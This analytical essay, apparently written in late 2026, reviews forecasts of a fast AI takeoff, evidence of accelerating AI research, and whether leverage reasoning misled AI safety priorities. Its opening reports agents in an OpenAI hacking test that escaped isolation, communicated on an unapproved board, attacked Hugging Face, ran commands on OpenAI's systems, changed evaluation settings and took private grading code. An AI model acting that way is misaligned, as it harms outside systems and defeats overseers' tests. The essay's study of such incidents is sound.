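In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. The break-in looked like misuse from Hugging Face's side, but there was no malicious user. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored rather than steal the answers. On July 19, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

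There were other such cases. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

The distinction between misuse and misalignment still matters for deciding who is responsible, but it matters less for defending a computer. Better passwords and faster updates protect against both a criminal with ARTEX and an agent that has left its test environment. The companies' cyber thresholds are also useful in both cases, because a model that can hack well is dangerous whether someone misuses it or it acts on its own. At least for hacking, this weakens the complaint that the focus on misuse took attention away from loss of control.

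AI companies' other safeguards against misuse include checking who their customers are, refusing harmful requests and closing the accounts of people who break the rules. None of these would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

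## Whether the fast takeoff scenario was ruled out too early, 2025 and 2026

By 2023 the evidence had turned against Yudkowsky's forecast of a small project that suddenly overtakes the world. This did not show that a fast takeoff was unlikely, because a takeoff starts at roughly human-level AI and all the progress up to then had been below that level.

Steady progress can turn into a fast takeoff without any jump. Suppose AI's research ability takes a year to double, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before because better AI does more of the work. The first eleven doublings take about four and a half years, and the next eleven take less than five months. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the last because the remaining improvements are harder to find, the first eleven take more than 40 years. The two paths complete their second doubling only about five months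 apart, so an observer at that point would struggle to tell which path the world was on.

### Yudkowsky's concession

Yudkowsky has admitted to one mistake about speed. In 2008 he used a chart of intelligence that put a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, with a chimpanzee well below both. In 2025 a social media user wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that this tiny gap was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that the distance was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

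Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research and once worked at MIRI, welcomed the admission. He had considered the chart the most obvious case where Yudkowsky was wrong and had not publicly reckoned with it. Some readers objected that the chart was about how much room there is above Einstein, not about time. Shlegeris accepted this and called his own reading sloppy. Yudkowsky then replied that Shlegeris's first reading was correct, and that he himself had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

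Shlegeris also remembered a much stronger claim from his time at MIRI, where people expected AI to go from almost useless for intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. He thought many of their other predictions made sense only if that was true. The claim has failed, because language models had by then been useful for some intellectual work for more than two years and were nowhere near able to overpower humanity.

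Other readers thought it was too soon to call the old forecasts a big mistake. One pointed out that the best language models could barely reason until December 2024, and eight months later two of them had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If models passed human comprehension a couple of years after that, this reader argued, the chart would look very accurate in hindsight. Someone replied that even a few years is far slower than Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours". Scott Alexander had once illustrated a sudden takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and vastly superhuman on February 1.

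A better objection was that the takeoff had not started. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy, and AI had no discernible effect on that growth in 2025, so there was little evidence yet about whether the takeoff would be slow. He had also expected weaker AI to transform the world before very powerful AI arrived. The world still looks fairly normal, so anyone who expects superintelligence in two or three years is predicting something close to what he called a fast takeoff.

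The Olympiad results also settled a bet. In 2021 Christiano had given AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Yudkowsky won, but the result favors his view by only about two to one, since he also thought a gold medal was unlikely. A reader who reviewed part of their debate thought Christiano looked mildly better overall, because he had predicted smoother progress in coding and more investment and revenue before human-level AI.

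Some readers suspected that the slow climb from village idiot to Einstein was peculiar to language models. Models can easily learn to copy ordinary people because the internet is full of their writing, but they have much less text to teach them to think like Einstein. On this view, a different kind of AI could still cross the gap quickly. Another reader replied that progress had not slowed at the human level, since the length of tasks models could complete had kept growing at least as fast as before.

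### Byrnes and a new kind of AI

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the fullest recent defense of the sudden takeoff scenario. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it resembled the human brain, doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence and expects researchers to discover a much more powerful design. He cites the brain as evidence that such a design exists, because people invented language, science and industry without an earlier civilization to imitate.

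Byrnes expected little warning before superintelligence. Language models learned human skills from human writing, so even weak ones could do something worth paying for. An AI that had to work everything out for itself would look unimpressive until it was good at doing so, and by then little would keep it from passing the human level. Byrnes guessed that 30 person-years of research or less might separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. He also thought the new design would need far less computing power than today's models, which revives Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement" scenario.

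The main reply is that the world around such a discovery has changed. Christiano had argued that AI projects now cost billions of dollars, and that a takeover by nine people looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it did in 2008. He thought the relevant question was whether a $10 trillion company could explosively grow into a $300 trillion one. A company of that size would probably find the new design first or copy it soon after, and its existing models would help it do so. Christiano's general argument against jumps also applies, because someone would probably build a worse version of the new design before anyone built a good one.

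Byrnes's point about imitation is a good reply to that last argument, since a worse version might attract no money or attention. But his scenario is hard to test because it concerns a design nobody has found, so steady progress in language models is only weak evidence against it.

Some evidence supports his view that today's AI leans heavily on human writing. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's best public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times more efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. But their largest runs used only about 1/30,000 as much computing power as GPT-3, and some design improvements help only in large models.

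### Benchmark scores in 2026

AI progress has sped up at least once since 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress around the time of the first reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. One of its four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change. Developers had not been training their models for those conditions.

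The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. The index can show whether the leading models are departing from that trend, but it is a poor guide to how much more they can do in practice. The size of a point depends on how Epoch combines the benchmarks, much as ten points of IQ need not mean the same thing at 90 and at 140.

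METR also measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. It originally estimated that this length doubled every 7 months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the more recent models fit a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which raises the yearly increase from 3.3-fold to about tenfold.

The most detailed study so far covers a single company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they had access to internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When other developers' models are included, the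 estimate falls to 1.4 times.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

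Anthropic's faster progress may have come from a new training method rather than from AI agents doing research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, pointed out in November 2026 that OpenAI's scores had started to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's had done the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nobody attributes OpenAI's speedup to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The likely cause was large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later. If so, there is no particular reason to expect its speedup to cause further acceleration.

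METR had seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist had not, and its staff were not seeking a dramatic result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz agrees that public models alone could suggest a single step up, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

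### Text prediction at OpenAI

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that companies normally keep secret, showing how well the company's models predict text before any reinforcement learning (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed the 13 models for METR. Loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it had fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster and enough to match more than five years of the earlier decline in nine months.

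Loss falling at seven times the old rate would be alarming if it came from AI improving AI, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and could then have caught up quickly by using chips it already had. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The published figures fit this account, since loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Averaged over the four years since GPT-3.5, loss fell by about 0.05 a year, roughly double the old rate.

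The measurement may also be inaccurate. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact, because OpenAI used only a small sample of code and changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns later. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among freely downloadable reasoning models with the same loss, scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall.

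Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it to limit AI development. The sharp break in OpenAI's loss has no equivalent in the capability indexes. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use longer output.

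### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI reported on November 18 that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A share of tasks is not a speed-up. Suppose that agents do a fraction *s* of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes faster by a factor of

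$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

The factor is 1.3 when *s* is 23% and 1.9 when *s* is 46%, but it reaches 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. A company could therefore automate its research at a steady pace for years, see modest benefits, and get most of the acceleration at the end. OpenAI's 46% can't simply be put into the formula, because it covers tasks of one length that people chose to hand over, but it does show that agents are quickly taking on more of the work.

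By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

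Then, in an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements can be true, since AI might contribute a great deal to each new model while the overall pace stays the same if improvements are getting harder to find. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, but it describes only what had happened by then.

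### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A fast takeoff depends crucially on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Tom Davidson's 2023 model implied even odds of a takeoff lasting less than three years. After METR's study of Anthropic, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that he had become much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

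He split the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor produces more research, and more research produces better AI. The evidence on labor impressed him most, because a moderate rise in ability had brought a large rise in useful work. He was less sure that more labor could keep producing more research. Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments. That is evidence against the economists who expected an immediate bottleneck, but a shortage could still appear later. Research also seemed to yield slightly more progress than he had expected, partly because reinforcement learning had made gains easier to find.

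Another factor that could slow a takeoff is that some new methods work well only in very large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If much past progress came from such techniques, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would make less progress than the historical record suggests. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their progress, and he wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

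Mowshowitz is more alarmed. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. Davidson thinks it "still could go either way". Even if the acceleration doesn't continue, he expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times faster, and he doesn't think the world can handle that.

### Familiar, continuous and slow

Arguments against a fast takeoff often mix up three claims: that AI progress came from a familiar design, that it was continuous, and that it will stay slow.

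The evidence for a familiar design is strong. Today's leading models still begin as large networks that learn to predict text, as GPT-3 did, though reinforcement learning now plays a much larger part in their training. Byrnes may be right that a better design is possible, but nobody has built one yet.

Progress has also been broadly continuous. The rate has changed, perhaps by a factor of two, but no company has jumped from obscurity to dominance. About a week after Claude Fable 5.2 set its record, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. Outsiders should be careful about concluding that progress is continuous, because they see only released models. If a company kept several generations for its own use, progress that looked gradual to its staff could look like a sudden jump to everyone else.

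By most of these measures, AI is improving faster than it was in 2023, so the evidence does not support the claim that progress will stay slow. The disagreement is about how much faster it is improving, why, and whether the cause will last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

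People who ruled out a fast takeoff in 2023 because language models had improved steadily concluded more than their evidence supported. They were right to stop expecting one to start in a basement. A fast takeoff from the position of late 2026 would probably start inside one of a few very large companies, on hardware that governments can count, and sometimes with outside evaluators present. MIRI had prepared for a takeoff without any of these features.

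## How much leverage reasoning contributed to the errors

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord credited the whole field with thinking about leverage, but Yudkowsky had prepared for a sudden takeoff because he thought one was likely. To blame leverage reasoning for a wrong priority, a critic needs evidence that people used it when they chose that priority, and a reason to think they would have chosen differently without it.

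| What got little effort | Was leverage a stated reason at the time? | Causes with better evidence | Would priorities have differed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI from large projects | By Cotton-Barratt and Ord, but not by Yudkowsky | Wrong probabilities, deference to a few thinkers | Probably not |
| AI built with current methods | By MIRI in 2016, to defend theoretical work | Wrong probabilities, researchers' skills and tastes | A little, mainly at MIRI |
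| Regulation through computing power | None known | Belief that hardware mattered little, too few experts | Probably not |
| Active governments | None known before 2023 | Distrust of government, no known useful policy, lack of political skill | Probably not |
| Misuse | Only a remark in 2016 that other people were working on it | A narrow definition of AI safety, doubt that misuse could cause extinction | Perhaps |

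The last column is a judgment, and people may have had reasons they never wrote down. Leverage reasoning is most likely to have changed priorities on misuse, but leaving most of cybersecurity to the security profession looks fairly sound in hindsight, and the worst choices had other causes.

### One wrong belief behind several errors

Wrong probabilities are the strongest candidate for the main cause, because one mistake about how AI would be built could lead to most of the others. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small team builds a program that takes off suddenly. People who expected this had little reason to control chips or talk to governments, or to worry about criminals, who would have no time to misuse the program before it became unstoppable. They would have neglected these subjects, and large projects, even if they had never thought about leverage.

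Some people in the field did expect a more gradual takeoff. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), a Center on Long-Term Risk essay last revised in 2019, predicts a "soft takeoff" in which many parts of society adjust together, though it doesn't rule out a sudden one.

Such views had little effect on priorities, partly because few people set those priorities. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The work was split roughly evenly between the two, and MIRI's agenda put little emphasis on deep learning. A few people's opinions about the future of AI therefore decided what about half the field did. Deference made their mistakes more harmful, but it doesn't explain why they made them.

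The neglect of governments also had causes unrelated to leverage. AI Impacts reported in February 2017 that spending on strategy had grown by only about 20% in 2016, while total spending had doubled. It thought this was probably because nobody had a clear way to train people for non-technical work. Organizations also did little public outreach because they feared framing the issue badly. These explanations are better evidence than those given after ChatGPT, because they date from before governments became active.

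Leverage reasoning can mislead people even when their estimates are right. The planner with 20 researchers should have assigned 14 to the fast takeoff and 6 to the slow one. But if 20 independent researchers each ask where the first extra person would do the most good, all 20 will choose the fast takeoff, because each ignores that the others are making the same calculation.

Ngo makes a broader version of this criticism in *What just happened* (2026), a history of the field. He writes that people reasoned about their marginal impact, even though their actions often had large effects because so few others took superintelligence seriously. He thinks they should have asked what policy they would recommend to the whole field. His main examples are decisions that sped up AI development, such as founding OpenAI, rather than the choice between fast and slow takeoffs. The criticism still applies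 to a field of a few dozen people who read the same essays.

### What people in the field blamed

McLean did his 17 interviews between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and what would reduce the risk. Then he asked whether the AI safety community had made, or was making, any big mistakes. He chose people partly for their seniority and variety of opinions and backgrounds, and partly because they were easy to reach.

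Nine of them thought the field relied too much on certain theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Eight thought it was too insular, six criticized how it communicated with the public, and four thought its members deferred too much to a few leaders. Three said it had underestimated what public support and government policy could achieve.

These numbers don't measure how much damage each mistake did. McLean didn't ask people why the field had chosen its priorities, so he learned little about leverage. But several complaints support other explanations. Jamie Bernardi attributed the neglect of policy to mistrust of governments, doubt that people could coordinate, and a dislike of consensus views. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that people wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work.

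Elmore's explanation is hard to test because someone who enjoys mathematics may also have good reasons to think it's useful. But it fits what happened to MIRI's machine-learning agenda, whose leader preferred theory to experiments and soon spent most of her time on other problems.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who used to work at MIRI, defended the theoretical work. He said that when MIRI did much of it, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best available option. He thought the best work was now all empirical.

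This is also a leverage argument, but it is based on which problems researchers could make progress on rather than which ones others would neglect. It is a good defense of MIRI's work in 2008 but a weaker one for the years after about 2016, when Christiano and others had already proposed problems that people could study in existing systems.

One reader of the interviews replied that some useful experiments didn't need a general-purpose model. In 2022, researchers trained a program to beat a superhuman Go program by exploiting its blind spots. The reader thought someone could have done this soon after Leela Zero, a freely available Go program, came out in 2017. Researchers could also have studied the inner workings of other specialized networks by then. Such experiments would have shown that a system can be superhuman and still fail badly, but revealed little about how a language model might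 deceive its users.

Running such experiments about five years late is a smaller mistake than ignoring current methods from the start. It is also easier to show, because anyone could have downloaded the Go program.

### Whether other people took care of it

The case for preparing first for a fast takeoff included Cotton-Barratt and Ord's forecast that a slow takeoff would attract so much help that the total amount of safety work might be "hundreds of times" what had been done before. The growth of the field since 2014 is a partial test of that forecast.

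| Year | Spending or grants | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | no estimate |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | at most about 30 |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | no estimate |
| 2022 | no estimate | about 400 |
| 2024 | $111 million | no estimate |
| 2025 | about $566 million | about 1,100 |
| 2026 (expected) | about $1.85 billion | no estimate |

The amounts up to 2016 come from AI Impacts and include rough estimates of company spending. The 2024 total comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and the last two totals are sums of the donor figures listed by Manifund. Because these sources cover different things, the real increase between 2024 and 2025 was probably smaller than it looks. Manifund's figures count some money twice when one fund gives to another, and Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general.

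The staff numbers for 2022 and 2025 come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which puts 600 of the 1,100 in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. It estimates each organization's staff from public information such as team pages and research output. One reader thought it had missed dozens of organizations. The limit of 30 for 2015 is another reader's recollection of how many people researched existential risk from AI. The author had estimated about 50 but agreed that this was too high.

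Funding grew about 320-fold between 2014 and 2025, while the number of people grew perhaps 40-fold between 2015 and 2025. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's comparison was with all earlier work, not a single year of it. If the field had spent $10 million in total by the end of 2014, the grants for 2025 and 2026 together are about 240 times that. The increase they imagined has happened in dollars but not in people. The number of people is the better measure of how much work gets done, because companies and nonprofits now pay safety researchers much more than they did in 2014.

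The leverage argument also depends on who supplied the help. Coefficient, which has funded AI safety for about a decade, accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total. Manifund observed in July 2026 that the big donors had all been in the field for a long time, except the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly concerned people. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026, but by November 1 the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it said in June it was finalizing.

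These donor lists leave out governments and most of what companies spend. In the 2025 staff count, the British and American government institutes and the European AI Office employ about 135 of the 1,100 people. The safety and governance teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta add about 110, though readers thought the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind were too low. Outsiders did help, but the field's established donors and organizations produced most of the growth.

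The forecast that gradual scenarios would receive plenty of attention came partly true because people in the field recruited staff, started organizations and persuaded donors. If they had all left gradual scenarios to others, those scenarios would have received less attention. This is a problem for anyone who treats neglectedness as independent of what the field itself does.

The forecast was about what would happen after AI reached roughly human level, so a takeoff could still attract far more people. But the field is now so much larger that another increase of that size would be extraordinary. Even 200 times the 2025 workforce would be 220,000 people, more than half of the roughly 400,000 who worked on Apollo. Today's 1,100 people would also be available in a fast takeoff. Both effects of this growth make the gap in leverage between fast and slow takeoffs smaller than it seemed in 2014.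 With a ratio of 40 instead of 100, for example, the middle threshold in the earlier break-even calculation rises from about 17% to 33%.

Funding for AI safety may grow substantially. According to the technology news site TNW, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth of that each year would amount to $37 billion, about 20 times the AI safety total for 2026. Only part would go to AI safety, and the amount depends on the value of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinize.

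### A fuller version of the argument

Forethought's January 2026 note is the most careful recent version of leverage reasoning. It accepts that early AI would be more neglected and carry a higher risk of takeover, but it also considers what people could do with extra years.

The note separates two ways of improving the future:

$$\text{takeover impact} = \text{reduction in takeover risk} \times \text{value of a future without takeover}$$

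$$\text{trajectory impact} = \text{improvement in that value} \times \text{probability of avoiding takeover}$$

If someone could reduce the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in either 2027 or 2035, the reduction would be worth more in the year when avoiding a takeover was more likely to lead to a good future.

To estimate this, two authors each multiplied four probabilities: that a tiny group does not take control of the world's resources, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough people with good values have power, and that society does not go badly wrong while working out what to value. For 2035, one author used 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which gives 0.27. That author got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.14 for 2045. The other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043 for the three dates.

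Both therefore thought a world without takeover would be about 30% to 50% more valuable if AI automated AI research by 2035 instead of 2027. They rated 2027 lower mainly because a small group would be more likely to seize power, and 2045 lower mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence. In the first author's estimates, the four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than the published 0.14. This doesn't change the ranking, but it reduces 2035's advantage over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

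More time would also give the field more resources. Forethought says the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. This growth counts against the simple argument that early AI deserves more effort because fewer people will be ready for it.

Forethought's advice differs by group. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on early AI, because they can reduce the risk of a takeover much more if AI arrives soon. Donors should plan for dates closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. People working to improve a future without a takeover should probably plan for later dates, because Forethought expects that humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives later.

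This is an improvement on telling a whole field to prepare for one scenario. But the authors' scores for the same date differ by a factor of three to five, and they describe many of the underlying numbers as "illegible guesses". Before making the estimates, they expected the late scenario to look best. They consider the idea of including the value of the future more important than their figures for it.

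Adding this factor gives a planner one more number to get wrong, and someone who already prefers a scenario can usually find plausible estimates to support it. The note also sets aside how likely the dates are, and the field's most damaging mistakes involved errors in that kind of judgment.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Critics cite four surprises, which they selected because they happened. To know whether the field showed bad judgment, we would also need to know how many other unlikely scenarios it rightly passed over.

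Suppose the field had considered 20 scenarios and correctly judged each to be 10% likely. It should have expected two of them to happen, and if they were independent, there would have been a 13% chance of four or more. With 40 scenarios, the expected number would be four. Nobody kept a list of the scenarios considered, so a count of four surprises is very little evidence that the probabilities were wrong.

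At least two low-priority scenarios did not happen. Hanson thought brain emulations might come before AI, and Jones expected huge projects within months of GPT-3.

The four surprises also shared a cause, which was that AI advanced by enlarging known systems. This took enormous amounts of hardware, which regulators could count, and the companies that owned it were too large for governments to overlook. It also produced language models that were cheap and general enough for criminals to use. Because of this shared cause, the surprises are weaker evidence of generally bad judgment than four independent ones would be, but they show how much depended on a single belief about how people would build AI.

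The field also gave high priority to scenarios that did occur. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and are tempted to neglect safety to finish sooner. Several companies are now in such a race. The field worried most about an AI that pursues aims nobody intended, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued such aims, though without catastrophic results.

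The field's largest bet was that AI would matter at all. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who criticized effective altruists in 2015 for their interest in AI, admits in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that he was wrong. He had doubted the danger partly because few mainstream institutions seemed worried. If it were real, he reasoned, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He has since concluded that these institutions were worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it. Matthews now works for Coefficient, so he has an interest in the field's reputation, but his original article is public and his prediction clearly failed.

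Being right about AI's importance does not show that the early work helped. A reader of Matthews's essay argued that companies would have done much of the same research anyway, because customers want reliable products. Another suggested that early safety advocates may have made the AI race start sooner and become more intense. These are reasonable doubts about the field's effect, which is a separate question from whether it foresaw the right problems.

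Daniel Filan, one of McLean's interviewees, also pointed out that not long before language models became popular, many people expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble DeepMind's AlphaGo, because that was the breakthrough people were excited about. He wondered whether people who now expect language models to lead all the way to general intelligence were making the same mistake. If they are, the field may again have prepared too narrowly, this time for language models, which its critics blame it for having missed.

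### Whether a small field should specialize

A few dozen people couldn't have prepared for everything. If a research topic needs five people before it produces anything useful, a field of 30 can support six topics at most. MIRI may have done more good by taking one neglected approach seriously than by doing a little of everything.

Ngo defends MIRI on related grounds. In a reply to readers of *What just happened*, he says its plan "failed gracefully" because the first step was to understand agency rather than to spend a lot of money building systems that nobody understood. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the field's early debates, objected that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo's defense fits MIRI's actions better than its plans, since MIRI never built that AI.

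People disagree about how much the specialization produced. Ngo still considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that is reliably good to promote. An early contributor to agent foundations disagreed, calling it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI that companies are building now.

The need to specialize can justify having one main topic, but not choosing that topic on weak evidence. This justification also weakened as the field grew. AI Impacts counted more than 50 organizations with AI safety programs in 2016. MIRI was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows, while Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. AI Impacts recommended that more people develop the research program of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so that the field would not depend so heavily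 on one approach. By then the field could have assigned a few people to current methods, computing power and draft laws while MIRI continued with its theory.
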